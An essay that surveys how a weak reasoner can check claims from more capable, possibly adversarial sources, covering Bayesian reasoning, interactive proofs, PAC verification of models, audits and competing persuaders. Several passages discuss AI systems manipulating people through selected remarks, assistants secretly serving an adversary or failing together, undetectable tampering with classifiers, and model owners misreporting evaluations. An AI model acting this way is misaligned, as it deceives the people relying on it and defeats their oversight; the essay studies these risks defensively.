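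Alexander escaped when he read other cranks. Each one's case seemed unanswerable, but their theories contradicted one another. Noah's Flood couldn't be a memory of both the fall of Atlantis and a change in the Earth's orbit. If five incompatible theories all convince a reader, at least four are wrong. He concluded that he couldn't judge arguments in this field, and he now accepts what professors of archaeology say.

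He justifies this with Bayes' rule. If a false claim is as likely as a true one to come with a convincing argument, the argument is no evidence for the claim. Suppose someone gives an unusual claim a credence of 2% and knows that 90% of true claims of this kind come with an argument she can't fault. If 90% of the false ones do too, she should stay at 2%. If only 9% of the false ones do, her credence should rise to about 17%.

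It is rational to ignore an argument when the listener can't tell good arguments from bad ones in that field and other people have the skill and motive to construct bad ones. Alexander still trusts his own judgement in most other matters. He thinks an uneducated person has reason to be more stubborn, because politicians, dishonest businessmen and smooth-talking lovers could otherwise talk them into anything.

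But his argument doesn't justify his refusal to admit "even the slightest possibility" that the other person is right. Under Bayes' rule, he should keep his prior, which may be above zero. A householder who gives 2% credence to a stranger's claim that her boiler is leaking gas should still open a window.

This policy also keeps the listener from learning strange truths that she could learn only from an argument. Suppose she hears 100 strange claims, each with an excellent argument, and five are true. By refusing them all, she avoids 95 errors but misses five truths, one of which might matter more than all the errors together. What sounds strange also depends on her upbringing. Alexander notes that in some circles it sounds weird to say that astrology doesn't work. He adds that only people without this habit of refusing can discover that something basic is wrong and persuade others to consider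 it.

An adversary can exploit a listener's refusal to consider arguments in several ways. It can reach her first, as parents and cults can, because someone who ignores arguments will keep whatever she already believes. It can also corrupt the experts she defers to, which may be easier than persuading her. Or it can convince her that she can't work out what is true. For example, a company facing a true accusation could publish so many plausible and contradictory accounts that the public gives up trying to judge.

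### Believing only what an adversary couldn't have reversed

*Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It* (Cooper, Lu and colleagues, 2021) turns a similar caution into a formal rule. The paper is about comparisons between methods of training a machine-learning model. Each method has settings called hyperparameters, and researchers usually try a range of values and report the best result, so the choice of range can determine which method wins. In one image-recognition experiment, a method called Adam did worse than two simpler methods when the researchers varied one of its settings, but just as well when they varied two. The first difference looked statistically significant, so a significance test wouldn't have revealed the problem.

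Cooper and colleagues model the worst case with a version of Descartes's demon. The demon can run trials with any permitted settings, delete the results it dislikes and show the researcher the rest. Unlike Descartes's demon, it has limited time. It can choose the seed for the computer's random number generator but can't foresee which numbers that seed will produce.

Call the researcher's ordinary way of drawing conclusions the naive method. It is open to deception if a demon could, within time t, get it to conclude p and could instead have got it to conclude not-p. The defended reasoner follows a stricter rule:

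B\*p = Bₙp and not ◇ₜBₙ(not-p)

Bₙp means that the naive method yields the conclusion p, and B\*p means that the defended reasoner believes p. The symbol ◇ₜ means that the demon has a strategy that is certain to bring something about and takes at most time t on average. The defended reasoner therefore believes p only if the naive method yields p and no demon could have made it yield not-p in the time available.

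The proof that this rule works is by contradiction. Suppose a demon could make the defended reasoner believe p and could also make it believe not-p. To make it believe p, the demon would have to reach a position from which it couldn't make the naive method conclude not-p within time t. Cooper and colleagues assume that if the demon can't do this from such a position, it couldn't do it from the start. But the defended reasoner believes not-p only if the naive method does, so a demon that could make the defended reasoner believe not-p could also make the naive method conclude not-p, which contradicts the previous step.

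The assumption in the middle of the proof is reasonable if the demon starts with no results, because it can always erase its work and start again. It is less safe if the adversary starts with evidence that it can destroy. Suppose a car seller has two files, one favorable to the car and one unfavorable, and burns the unfavorable one. If the buyer asks whether anyone could now produce a file that would change her mind, the answer is no, so she should instead ask what the seller could have shown her before he burned it.

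Cooper and colleagues admit that it may be impractical to work out everything a demon could do, so they propose a version for random search, in which the researcher picks settings at random. She divides her trials into groups, applies the naive method to each, and accepts a conclusion only if every group supports it. If each group is equally likely to favour either of two methods, ten groups will all favour a particular one only about once in 1,024 attempts. A demon that wants that result will usually fail many times before getting it.

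The number of groups she needs grows only with the square root of the demon's time, as long as the permitted ranges of settings don't differ too much. She needs ten times as many groups against a demon with 100 times as much time. So an honest researcher can protect herself against an adversary with far more computing power than she has, but she would lose this protection if the demon could foresee the random numbers.

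The drawback of this defence is that the reasoner often reaches no conclusion. Cooper and colleagues tested a looser version, in which the reasoner accepts a conclusion if a large enough share of samples support it. They applied it to the claim that the simpler methods, SGD and Heavy Ball, beat Adam. They ran each method 200 times, drew 10,000 small samples from the results and recorded the majority conclusion in each sample.

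| Comparison | Samples rejecting the claim | Conclusion if 75% must agree | If 80% must agree | If 90% must agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD against Adam | 78.8% | Reject | None | None |
| Heavy Ball against Adam | 83.2% | Reject | Reject | None |

The full rule guarantees only that no demon can choose which of two opposite conclusions the reasoner reaches. If the naive method is wrong whatever the demon does, the defended reasoner can be wrong too. The demon can still keep the reasoner from reaching any conclusion, which is enough for an adversary who benefits from doubt.

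Alexander applied an informal version of this rule to ancient history. He had reason to think a skilled author could have convinced him of the opposite view, so he drew no conclusion from being convinced. Unlike the defended reasoner, he still has a belief, because he accepts the experts' view.

### When the reasoner can't list the threats

Cooper and colleagues know what their demon can do. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who has discussed these ideas with Habryka, thinks the hardest cases are those where the reasoner doesn't know which routes the adversary might use, unlike a general who has a long border to defend against a cleverer enemy but knows where the border is. Ngo argues that ordinary probability can't represent an adversary who might do something the reasoner hasn't thought of. He wants a theory of *Knightian uncertainty*, meaning uncertainty the reasoner can't express as probabilities.

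Habryka thinks it is enough to assume a very large number of routes and a more intelligent adversary. Another participant points out that Bayesian models handle the used-car market well. Ngo agrees that this market is too simple to show the problem, since the buyer knows the seller is hiding the car's quality.

Ngo's point seems right for a bounded reasoner. Such a reasoner can give a 5% credence to "a trick I haven't thought of", but to apply Bayes' rule she must also estimate how likely her evidence would be if someone were using that trick. She can't do this without some idea of what the trick is.

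One response is to reason with a set of probabilities and prepare for the worst member of the set. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* introduces a theory of this kind called infra-Bayesianism, which grew out of Vanessa Kosoy's research on learning. It first shows how badly a Bayesian can do if the truth isn't among her hypotheses. Suppose she assumes a coin has a fixed bias and estimates it from past tosses, but the coin lands heads once, then tails twice, heads four times, tails eight times, and so on. However long she watches, at the end of each run she gives a probability of about two thirds to the side that won't appear in the next run.

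The main example is a betting game. Omega, a powerful predictor, has two yes-or-no questions, and each answer is equally likely to be yes or no. Omega asks one of them, and the other player can bet on yes or no, or refuse to bet. A correct bet wins $1.10, and a wrong one loses $1. Bob, a Bayesian, assumes he has an even chance of being right, so he expects to gain 5 cents per bet.

But Omega knows the answers and can predict how Bob would bet on each question. If he would get either question wrong, Omega asks him one that he would get wrong. Bob would be right on both questions only a quarter of the time, so he loses 47.5 cents on average (¼ × 1.10 − ¾ × 1 = −0.475). He could avoid this loss if he realised that Omega's choice of question depends on his bets, but his model of the world rules out that dependence.

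Ingrid uses infra-Bayesianism, and her set of probabilities includes every way in which Omega's choice might depend on the answers. She values each option by its expected result under the worst member of the set. Betting has a negative value whichever answers she plans to give, and refusing is worth zero, so she refuses. She doesn't need to be as intelligent as Omega or to predict what it will ask.

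Ingrid could do better still with a private coin. If she tosses it after hearing the question and bets on yes for heads and no for tails, she will be right half the time whatever Omega asks. Her expected gain is 5 cents under every member of the set, so by her own rule she should bet.

Reasoning from the worst case can make someone refuse good offers. Suppose Ingrid is offered another bet at the same odds, and her chance of winning could be anything from 40% to 90%. In the worst case, her expected loss is 16 cents, so she refuses. If her chance is actually 80%, she has given up an expected gain of 68 cents. The *Hurwicz criterion* softens the rule by taking a weighted average of the worst and best cases. With a weight of 80% on the worst, the bet would be worth about 5 cents, so she would accept it. Ngo considers this a makeshift solution because it ignores everything between the two extremes.

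He also points out that worst-case reasoning doesn't solve the problem of unknown routes. Ingrid's set covers every question Omega might ask, so she is safe from all of them, but it may not cover the possibility that Omega will forge the answer sheet. The alarm in ℵ-IPOMDP at least goes off when none of the reasoner's models fits, but neither method can protect her from an attack she hasn't allowed for if it leaves no unusual trace.

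### Could a trusted assistant filter the messages?

Someone who can't recognise manipulation might employ an assistant who can. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, and Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about philosophy, have debated whether AI assistants could do this for people whose opponents also have advanced AI. Christiano imagines automated systems looking at most messages before he does and telling him what effect the sender intended, so that he can decide whether and how to read them.

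Christiano argues that recognising a manipulative message takes about as much skill as creating one. If an attacker writes many messages and picks the one most likely to make Christiano do something he would regret, an equally capable assistant can estimate the same likelihood and warn him. He would also require senders to leave a deposit or accept legal liability, so that attacks would cost them something even if the assistant caught only some.

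Dai asks about an attack that looks like an ordinary conversation. In the example, someone discusses ethics with Christiano for months, while an AI chooses each of that person's remarks to convert Christiano to an ideology. No message has to contain a threat or an obvious falsehood. If the conversation misleads Christiano, he may make a philosophical error that neither he nor his assistant knows how to detect.

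Christiano's reply resembles the result that a Bayesian's expected credence after seeing new evidence equals their current credence. Suppose the assistant is estimating what Christiano would believe after ideal reflection. If it knows everything the attacker knows, the attacker can't expect to push its estimate in any particular direction. When a message predictably changes what Christiano says, the assistant will treat his statements as weaker evidence of what he would believe on reflection.

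The assistant might also notice that the remarks keep pushing opinion in the same direction. Suppose the effects of plausible remarks on a listener's opinion follow a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of one point. An attacker who drafts ten remarks each time and sends the most favourable one would shift the listener's opinion by about 1.5 points per remark sent, or 15 points after ten are sent. Ten remarks from someone with no agenda would rarely shift it by more than six or seven points in total, in either direction.

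But a sincere person with a good case would also keep pushing the listener in one direction. The assistant doesn't see the remarks that the attacker discarded, so it may not be able to tell remarks selected to manipulate it from a series of good arguments. Christiano acknowledges this difficulty for cases where the right conclusion depends on things that other people know and the assistant doesn't. He also admits that nobody has defined ideal reflection.

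Dai suggested that a filter might instead model what an honest version of each speaker would say and flag anything unusual. He worries that people would then avoid saying anything their friends' filters might reject, and that moral progress would depend on what the filters predicted. If the models were wrong, people might be unable to work together to improve them, because any proposal for a better filter could be part of an attack. Christiano prefers to judge a message by its effects rather than by whether its sender seems compromised. He thinks the problem isn't especially hard in principle but may still be too hard for civilisation to handle.

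His argument also requires the assistant to be about as capable as the attacker. A person with such an assistant depends on another party that knows more than she does, thinks faster, and controls what she reads. She could use a second assistant to check the first, but then she would have to trust the second.

Using more assistants to check each other's work helps only if they fail independently. Suppose each assistant has a 10% chance of secretly working for the adversary, and one honest assistant is enough to expose the others. With three independent assistants, the chance that all are corrupt is 0.1%. If the same company built all three, the chance may still be 10%, because a single compromise could corrupt them all. Adding more assistants also leaves the question of who checks the last one. The reasoner must either accept one of them on trust or be able to check its work herself, even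 though she couldn't have done that work.

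## What can a weak reasoner check without trusting the source?

Some answers are much easier to check than to find. Someone looking for the factors of 8,633 who tries the prime numbers in order will fail 23 times before reaching 89. If a stranger tells her that the factors are 89 and 97, she can confirm it with one multiplication. Similarly, a hard sudoku may take an evening to solve, but she can check a filled-in grid by confirming that every row, column and box contains each digit from 1 to 9 and that the printed clues are unchanged. She doesn't need to know who filled it in, because these checks would catch any error.

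Complexity theorists call the class of claims with short proofs of this kind NP. The proof's length and the time it takes to check grow no faster than some fixed power of the claim's length. But a filled-in grid can't prove that a sudoku has only one solution, or that a misprinted one has none. Those are claims about every possible grid, and even someone who has searched them all may have no short proof of the result.

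### Proof by questioning

In *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems* (1985), Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff widened the idea of proof to cover some claims that have no known short written proof. They compare an NP proof to one written in a book, and an interactive proof to one that a lecturer explains in class, where the audience can ask questions.

An *interactive proof* has two parties. The *prover*, who may have unlimited computing power, tries to convince the verifier of a claim. The verifier has only limited time to compute, but she can toss coins and let them decide what she asks. The proof must meet two conditions:

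- *Completeness*: if the claim is true, an honest prover can convince the verifier with very high probability.
- *Soundness*, as before: if the claim is false, no prover can convince her except with very small probability.

Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff point out that the verifier only has to trust the randomness of her own coin flips. She doesn't have to trust the prover or even know who he is.

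The verifier needs to toss coins. If she didn't, the prover could work out all her questions in advance and write down the whole conversation, which would then be an ordinary NP proof. *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity* (Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, 1991) adds that she must also tolerate a small risk of accepting a false claim, because without that risk she would again be limited to NP.

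### Two graphs and a secret coin

A graph is a set of points with lines joining some of them. Two graphs are *isomorphic* if relabelling the points of one can turn it into the other. Suppose two countries each have six towns and six roads. The roads form a single ring in one country and two separate triangles in the other. Every town has two roads in both countries, but no relabelling turns one map into the other.

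A prover can show that two graphs are isomorphic by giving the relabelling. To show directly that they aren't, he would have to rule out every relabelling, and a graph with 20 points has more than two billion billion of them. Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson give an interactive proof instead:

1. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the two graphs, shuffles its labels at random and sends the shuffled graph to the prover.
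2. The prover says which graph she started from.
3. She rejects the claim if he is wrong. If he is right, she repeats the test with a new coin toss and a new shuffle.

If the two graphs are not isomorphic, the shuffled graph matches only one of them, and a prover with enough computing power can find out which. If they are isomorphic, the shuffled graph is equally likely to have come from either, so the prover can only guess. He will be right in one round with probability 1/2 and in all 20 rounds with probability 1/2²⁰, which is less than one in a million. The verifier can send all 20 shuffled graphs at once.

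Unlimited computing power doesn't help a lying prover, because the shuffled graph contains no information about how the coin landed. Some other proofs, which cryptographers call "arguments", are sound only against provers with limited computing power, so a sufficiently capable adversary might get a false claim past the verifier.

The verifier can limit her risk of being fooled without knowing anything about the prover's motives or habits, because every strategy for passing off isomorphic graphs as different has the same tiny chance of success. A reasoner who only hears "yes" from a doubtful source has no such protection. Suppose the prover will answer correctly if he can, and the verifier starts with a credence of only 1% that the graphs differ. After 20 right answers, her credence should be above 99.99%.

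She learns much less from a wrong answer. The prover may have been unable to tell the graphs apart, or he may have answered wrongly to hide that they differ. Soundness doesn't stop a prover from withholding proof of a true claim.

The prover also has little opportunity to influence her in other ways during the conversation. She already knows the right answer to every question she asks, so if he answers them all correctly, she learns only that he could.

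This protocol depends on keeping the coin tosses secret from the prover. If he had an independent one-in-ten chance of seeing each toss, a false claim would pass all 20 rounds about once in 156,000 attempts instead of once in a million. If he saw every toss, it would always pass. Shafi Goldwasser and Michael Sipser proved that other protocols can replace secret coins with public ones, where the verifier reveals each toss as she makes it, as long as the prover can't predict the next one.

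### How far one prover can take a weak verifier

Interactive proofs work for far more than problems about graphs. In 1990 Adi Shamir proved that they cover exactly the class of questions called PSPACE, a result usually written IP = PSPACE. PSPACE contains the questions a computer can answer using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, however long the computer takes.

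Shamir built on a method by Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan that forces a prover who tells one lie to tell more. Suppose a rule involves 30 on-off switches and mentions each at most three times. The prover claims that exactly S of the roughly billion settings satisfy the rule. The verifier can't try them all, but she can rewrite the rule as a polynomial g that equals 1 for settings that satisfy it and 0 for the rest. If the claim is true, S equals the sum of g over all the settings.

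She asks the prover for a formula for this sum with the first switch left as an unknown x:

s(x) = Σ g(x, x₂, …, x₃₀), summed over every setting of the other 29 switches.

She checks that s(0) + s(1) = S. If S is false, the prover must send a false formula to pass this check. She then picks a random number r and asks him to prove the value of s(r) in the same way. A false formula and the true one can agree at no more than three values of x, so he will almost certainly have to defend another false claim, now about 29 switches. After 30 rounds, she can check the last claim herself by calculating g at her random numbers. If they work with remainders after division by a prime above two billion, the chance that a lying prover goes undetected is at most about 1 in 22 million.

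PSPACE includes questions such as whether the first player can force a win from a given position in the board game Hex. A written winning strategy might need a reply to every possible sequence of the opponent's moves, which would make it far too long to read. Shamir's theorem means that a verifier who could never find or read such a strategy can still use a conversation of manageable length to check that one exists.

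The theorem also implies that no single untrusted prover can convince such a verifier of the answer to a question outside PSPACE, although several provers who can't communicate with each other can convince her of the answers to harder questions. It doesn't guarantee that anyone has the computing power to act as the honest prover.

### What the guarantee takes for granted

Soundness holds against a prover of any intelligence, but only under certain conditions.

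| What the proof needs | In the graph example | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| A formally stated claim | "These two graphs are not isomorphic" | A question too vague to state exactly |
| An uncorrupted verifier | She shuffles and compares correctly | A deceiver that interferes with her reasoning or memory |
| Coins the prover can't predict | He can't foresee her choice of graph | An adversary that can predict her tosses |
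| True inputs | She has the graphs that the claim is about | An adversary that controls her evidence |

The sceptical arguments cast doubt on the last three conditions. Descartes's deceiver could make the verifier think that a wrong answer matched her coin toss, and the debasing demon could leave her with a memory of 20 rounds that she never carried out. A brain in a vat might carry out the protocol perfectly on graphs that the computer had substituted for the real ones. An interactive proof therefore protects the verifier from a prover who knows and computes more than she does, as long as he can reach her only through his answers, but it doesn't refute the sceptic.

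Having to state a claim formally causes problems even when no one is trying to deceive. An engineer could prove that a bridge design meets every written requirement, but if the requirements don't mention wind, the proof won't show that the bridge is safe.

Empirical claims are even harder to check because a verifier can't examine everything they cover, as she can with two graphs. A claim about a drug, for example, can cover everyone who will ever take it. The drug company could prove that it analysed a file of trial results correctly, but the file might leave out the patients who died.

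### Claims learned from data

Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020), in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, extend interactive proofs to this kind of claim with a method they call *PAC verification*. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". Suppose a company analyses a large amount of data and sells a lender a rule h for predicting which borrowers will repay. The lender wants to know whether h is nearly as good as the best rule in some class H. If L(h) is the share of borrowers that h gets wrong, and L(H) is the smallest share that any rule in the class gets wrong, the company's claim is

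L(h) ≤ L(H) + ε, where ε is a small margin.

An honest company must be able to convince the lender. A dishonest one, even with unlimited computing power, must have only a small probability δ of getting her to accept a rule that breaks this limit. The lender checks the claim on borrowers she has randomly sampled herself, and the aim is for this to take far less data than finding a good rule would.

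The weak reasoner can estimate a rule's error rate, L(h), by trying the rule on her sample. The lowest error rate in the rule's class, L(H), is harder to estimate because it depends on how well the other rules would do. Without knowing L(H), she can't tell whether a rule that is wrong 15% of the time is nearly the best in its class or much worse than the best.

For some classes of rules, the company can give the lender a short certificate. Suppose every rule in the class predicts repayment for borrowers whose credit score is at or above some cutoff. The company says that 12% of all borrowers scored below 500 and repaid, and another 12% scored 600 or more and defaulted. A cutoff of 500 or higher misclassifies everyone in the first group, and a lower cutoff misclassifies everyone in the second. Every cutoff therefore errs on at least 12% of borrowers, so a rule with an error of 13% is within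 one percentage point of the best. The lender can check each group's size to within two percentage points using about 1,000 randomly chosen borrowers.

Goldwasser and colleagues extend this certificate to rules with d separate cutoffs. The data needed to learn such a rule grow roughly in proportion to d, but the data needed to verify one grow only with the square root of d. If d rises from 100 to 10,000, the company needs about 100 times as much data and the lender about ten times as much. But the lender gets a weaker guarantee, since the rule's error can be up to twice the smallest possible error, plus ε.

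Verifying doesn't always take less data than learning. In the same paper, Goldwasser and colleagues construct a class for which the two take about the same amount. Shafer (2026), in *Interactive Proofs For Verifying ML*, cites a later theorem that applies to every class. However capable the prover is, the verifier must collect at least on the order of √d/ε² random samples herself, where d is now a standard measure of how complex the class is.

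Later work shows that the amount of data a checker needs depends heavily on what the source is trying to prove. *Verification of Statistical Properties* (Canonne, Polgar and colleagues, 2026) considers someone selling a dataset whose records fall into k categories. If the seller claims that all the categories are equally common, the buyer must draw on the order of √k records herself, even with his help. For a million categories, that is about 1,000 records. The buyer knows what equal frequencies look like, so she could work out an honest seller's answers on her own. If those answers let her check the claim with fewer records, she could also do so without him, which statisticians have proved is impossible.

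Checking the opposite claim, that the categories are far from equally common, takes only a constant number of records, however many categories there are. The graph protocol suggests how. The buyer could secretly toss a coin to decide whether to show the seller the category of a record from the dataset or a category she picked at random, then ask him which it was. If the categories were equally common, he could only guess.

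One published proof can also serve many people. *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms* (Michael Ngo and Michael Kim, 2026) describes a scheme in which a company analyses its data by asking k questions, each of which may depend on earlier answers, and publishes the answers with its conclusion. To produce reliable answers, the company needs an amount of data that grows with √k. A user checking them needs an amount that grows only with the logarithm of k, because the answers are fixed before she draws her sample and she can check them all against it. The guarantee applies to the user's own population, so a hospital's check will fail if its patients differ from the company's in a way that matters to the analysis.

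All of these checks assume that the verifier's sample is genuine. Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026), in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, acknowledge that fresh, independent samples are very difficult to guarantee in real conditions. They study a buyer who wants to check an AI model's error rate with its owner's help. If she needs to tell apart two error rates that differ by g, this help can reduce the number of cases she must evaluate from the order of 1/g² to 1/g. For a difference of one percentage point, that is roughly 100 cases instead of 10,000, apart from constant factors. But she must still collect all 10,000 cases herself, because the owner would control the input if he collected them for her.

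### Why a good record may mean little

Someone with no proof of a claim often relies on the source's record. Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) models a person deciding whether to trust someone whose motives she doesn't know. People in his models build a reputation by being reliably accurate and useful, and in some situations they benefit from exploiting that reputation.

Suppose a financial adviser earns $1,000 from a client for each honest recommendation and expects to make 20 more. His reputation with her is worth about $20,000. If one lie would end the relationship, he won't tell it for $5,000 but will for $50,000, and his record will be perfect until then. The client can protect herself by keeping what he could gain from any one lie below the value of their future business, but this gets harder as the relationship nears its end. When he expects to make only three more recommendations,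 that business is worth about $3,000 to him, so he will tell the $5,000 lie too.

Paul Christiano has raised a similar worry about sources that are truthful only when someone can check them. Suppose a mathematician has brilliant intuitions, as Srinivasa Ramanujan did, and every one that his colleagues manage to settle turns out to be right. They may start to trust him on questions they can't settle. But his record would look the same if he were truthful only to earn that trust. If they start out thinking it nine times as likely that he is always truthful as that he is truthful only when they can check, a thousand successful checks will leave that ratio unchanged.

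A source can't adapt to the checks if it doesn't know which claims someone will check. Goldwasser and colleagues use this idea in another of their protocols. The verifier needs a function's values at points she chooses, but she can learn values directly only at random points. She asks the prover for the values she needs and arranges her questions so that she already knows some of the answers. The prover can't tell which ones, so he risks exposure whenever he lies. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (Gur, Jahanara and colleagues, 2024) develops general tools for PAC verification and applies them to further classes of functions.

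### Random audits and the single lie

An auditor can check a random selection of a company's claims. If she checks each claim with a probability of 10%, and 20 of the claims are lies, her chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. If there is only one lie, her chance of catching it is just 10%, however important it is.

Random audits work best when a deceiver has to lie many times to achieve anything. Couteau and colleagues describe a simple example. The model's owner reports the result of each test case, and the buyer re-evaluates a random few. To move the average by one percentage point, the owner must misreport at least one case in 100. A buyer who re-evaluates 100 random cases then has about a 63% chance of finding a false report, and re-evaluating 300 raises the chance to about 95%. *Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution* (2025) uses the same technique for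 estimates of how training data affect a model. The verifier recalculates a small random part of the prover's work, and the paper proves that the few errors she might miss can't change the final estimate by much.

A penalty can deter a single lie, but it has to be large. If the auditor has a 10% chance of catching the lie, the penalty must be more than nine times what the liar would gain by getting away with it.

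The auditor could also check the most important claims every time. Suppose she can check 20 claims out of 200, and five of the 200 could each ruin the company's investors if false. If she checks those five and a random 15 of the others, she is certain to catch a lie about any of the five. If the other 195 contain 20 lies, she still has about an 80% chance of catching at least one. But she has to know which claims are dangerous and be able to tell whether a claim is true when she checks it.

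The proof about the 30 switches works better against a single lie, because a prover who gives a false total must then tell a series of further lies. For most empirical claims, nobody knows how to make one lie require so many others.

Audits and PAC verification can show that a rule is seldom wrong, but not that it is right in a particular case. A lending rule with a 1% error rate might make all its mistakes on applicants whom someone wanted it to reject. In 2022 cryptographers proved, under standard assumptions, that no efficient test can detect certain kinds of tampering with a trained classifier.

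## Do adversaries with conflicting goals reveal the truth?

Someone who can't check a company's claims can still listen to its competitor, which may know enough to spot a false claim and has a reason to expose it. Courts and election debates rely on the same idea. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, studied this idea in the case of verifiable disclosure, where the parties can withhold evidence but can't forge it.

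A sophisticated receiver may not need competing sources to learn the truth. Diners who know that every restaurant has a hygiene certificate, and that every owner wants to look good, will assume that a restaurant with no certificate in its window has the lowest score. A naive diner might instead assume that it has the average score of 3. Owners with a 1 or a 2 will then hide their certificates, and she will think their restaurants are cleaner than they are.

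Suppose a rival across the street also has a copy of the certificate and wants her to think badly of the place. He will show it to her if the score is 1 or 2, and the owner will show it if the score is 4 or 5. Both stay silent only if the score is 3, so her naive guess of 3 is right. If she had assumed a 2 or a 4 instead, one of them would have shown her the certificate whenever she was wrong.

This works because, whatever the truth is, someone gains from revealing it and can prove it. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) summarizes Milgrom and Roberts's result as showing that if in every possible case some sender wants the truth known, full revelation is the only equilibrium. The diner no longer has to interpret silence, but she must still be able to read a certificate. Competition also doesn't help her if the rival has no copy of the certificate or if one family owns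 both restaurants. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition generally isn't enough for a naive or poorly informed receiver unless the senders' interests are sufficiently opposed or she is trying to serve their interests.

### A lawyer for the defence

Without an opponent, the prosecutor wins 60 convictions out of 100 by implicating all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. Half of the implicated defendants are guilty, so the judge is 50% confident in the guilt of each, which is enough for her to convict.

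Suppose a defence lawyer, who wants acquittals whether or not his clients are guilty, can also commission an investigation and must report its results honestly. If he cleared the 30 innocent people, the other 30 would be convicted. He does better with a test that identifies one of the 30 guilty people and never implicates anyone innocent. That person is convicted, but the other 59 people whom the prosecutor implicated are now 29 guilty and 30 innocent. The judge's estimate of the probability that each is guilty falls to about 49%, so she acquits them all.

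The prosecutor could try a more cautious report that implicates only 15 innocent people, which would raise the judge's credence to 67%. The defence would then identify 16 of the guilty, leaving 14 guilty and 15 innocent people for the judge to acquit. In general, if the prosecutor implicates *m* innocent people, the defence can limit him to 31 − *m* convictions. He could have got 30 convictions by ordering a complete and accurate investigation, so he gains nothing by implicating anyone innocent.

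The defence lawyer can't safely leave the judge in doubt either. Suppose his test reports "innocent" for 90% of innocent people and 10% of guilty ones. The prosecutor can respond with an investigation that implicates the 30 guilty defendants and only three innocent ones. Of these 33, the defence's test will report "innocent" for about 3 guilty people and 2.7 innocent ones. The judge will still think that even these defendants are more likely guilty than not, so the prosecutor gets 33 convictions.

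Either lawyer can guarantee exactly 30 convictions by revealing everything. Since one lawyer's gain is the other's loss, neither can do better than that in equilibrium. But if a lawyer's investigation left the judge unsure about some defendants, his opponent could exploit that doubt to do better. So in equilibrium both lawyers reveal everything, and the judge gets all 100 verdicts right.

Ravindran and Cui (2022) prove a general version of this result in *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games*. Their senders choose investigations at the same time, and one investigation's errors don't depend on another's. If there are only two possibilities, every equilibrium reveals the true one unless the senders are indifferent to what the receiver learns, as when the judge sets a fine in proportion to her credence in guilt.

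When there are more than two possible truths, the receiver learns enough to choose her best action, but not necessarily more. In one example, an oil lobbyist and an environmental lobbyist commission reports on whether the threat from climate change is low, medium or high. If a politician would pass the same strong law for a medium or a high threat, she always learns whether the threat is low. She may not learn whether it is medium or high, because neither lobbyist gains from telling her. Ravindran and Cui also show that when the senders' interests are nearly but not exactly opposed, every equilibrium typically comes close to full revelation.

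In *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2016), each sender can tailor his investigation to every result that another sender's might produce. An outcome is then an equilibrium if, at each belief the receiver might end up with, no sender would gain on average by revealing more. Competition tends to increase information in this model because a sender can add to what the others reveal but can't take anything away.

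These results assume that investigations are free and that each side has many to choose from. Ravindran and Cui construct a case where each sender has only a few tests available. Either sender alone would move the receiver's credence from 50% to about 25% or 75%. When they compete, each runs a nearly uninformative test that spoils the other's plan, and her credence stays between about 47% and 53%. The example is artificial, but some real defence lawyers can't afford an investigation, and against them the prosecutor would still get his 60 convictions.

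### When neither side can prove anything

In cheap talk, a rival can contradict a false claim but can't disprove it. Vijay Krishna and John Morgan studied this problem in 2001 for someone who consults two perfectly informed experts in turn. They showed that consulting both is always better than consulting one if the experts are biased in opposite directions, but never better if they are biased in the same direction. The experts never reveal everything they know if each speaks only once, but full revelation may be possible if they can answer each other.

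The minister paying for a bridge could interview two engineers separately and spend the lower of their figures. Suppose each wants her to overspend by 0.1. If one tells the truth, the other can't raise her spending by exaggerating and doesn't want to lower it, so he may as well tell the truth too. But if she keeps to this rule and both add 0.1, she will spend exactly what they want, and neither will have a reason to change his figure.

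Marco Battaglini showed in 2002 that two advisers can reveal everything if the question has more than one dimension. Suppose the minister has to fund a bridge and a road, and the right amounts are $6 million and $4 million. Only her two advisers, a contractor and a bridge designer, know this. The contractor wants her to spend $1 million too much on each project, and the designer wants her to move $1 million from the road to the bridge. Each adviser is worse off the further her choice is from his own ideal.

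The minister asks the designer only for the right total, and the contractor only for how much more the bridge needs than the road.

| | Bridge: $5m | Bridge: $6m | Bridge: $7m |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Road: $5m** | Total of $10m | | Contractor's ideal (difference of $2m) |
| **Road: $4m** | | The right amounts | |
| **Road: $3m** | Difference of $2m | | Designer's ideal (total of $10m) |

If the designer truthfully says that the total is $10 million, the contractor can only move the minister along the diagonal from top left to bottom right. The point on that line closest to his ideal is the centre, so he tells her the true difference. Likewise, if the contractor tells the truth about the difference, the designer can only move her along the other diagonal, where the centre is again the point closest to his ideal. She can trust the contractor about the split because he wants a bigger total,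 and the designer about the total because he wants a different split.

The method works only if the minister knows each adviser's bias and the two biases point in different directions. If both advisers wanted only a bigger total, she could trust either of them about the split but neither about the total. Gentzkow and Kamenica point out that Battaglini's two advisers have the same information. The second would add nothing if the first were honest, and is useful only because their interests conflict.

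### What rivals agree about

The contractor and the designer disagree about the road, but both want $7 million for the bridge. If they met beforehand, they could agree that the designer would report a total of $11 million and the contractor a difference of $3 million. The minister would then spend $7 million on the bridge and $4 million on the road. Each adviser would be $1 million from his ideal, compared with about $1.4 million if both told the truth. Both must lie for the plan to work, because the contractor would end up about $1.6 million from his ideal if he lied alone.

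Adversaries with conflicting goals can leave a mistake uncorrected without colluding if neither would gain by correcting it. Two painkiller makers may dispute whose tablet is better, but both gain if people with back pain believe they need tablets. Suppose tablets help 60% of these patients, and a patient buys them if she thinks they are at least 50% likely to help her. If patients know only the 60% figure, they all buy, so neither company wants to find out which 40% are wasting their money. Patients may learn a lot about how the two tablets differ, but 40% of them will still take one that doesn't help.

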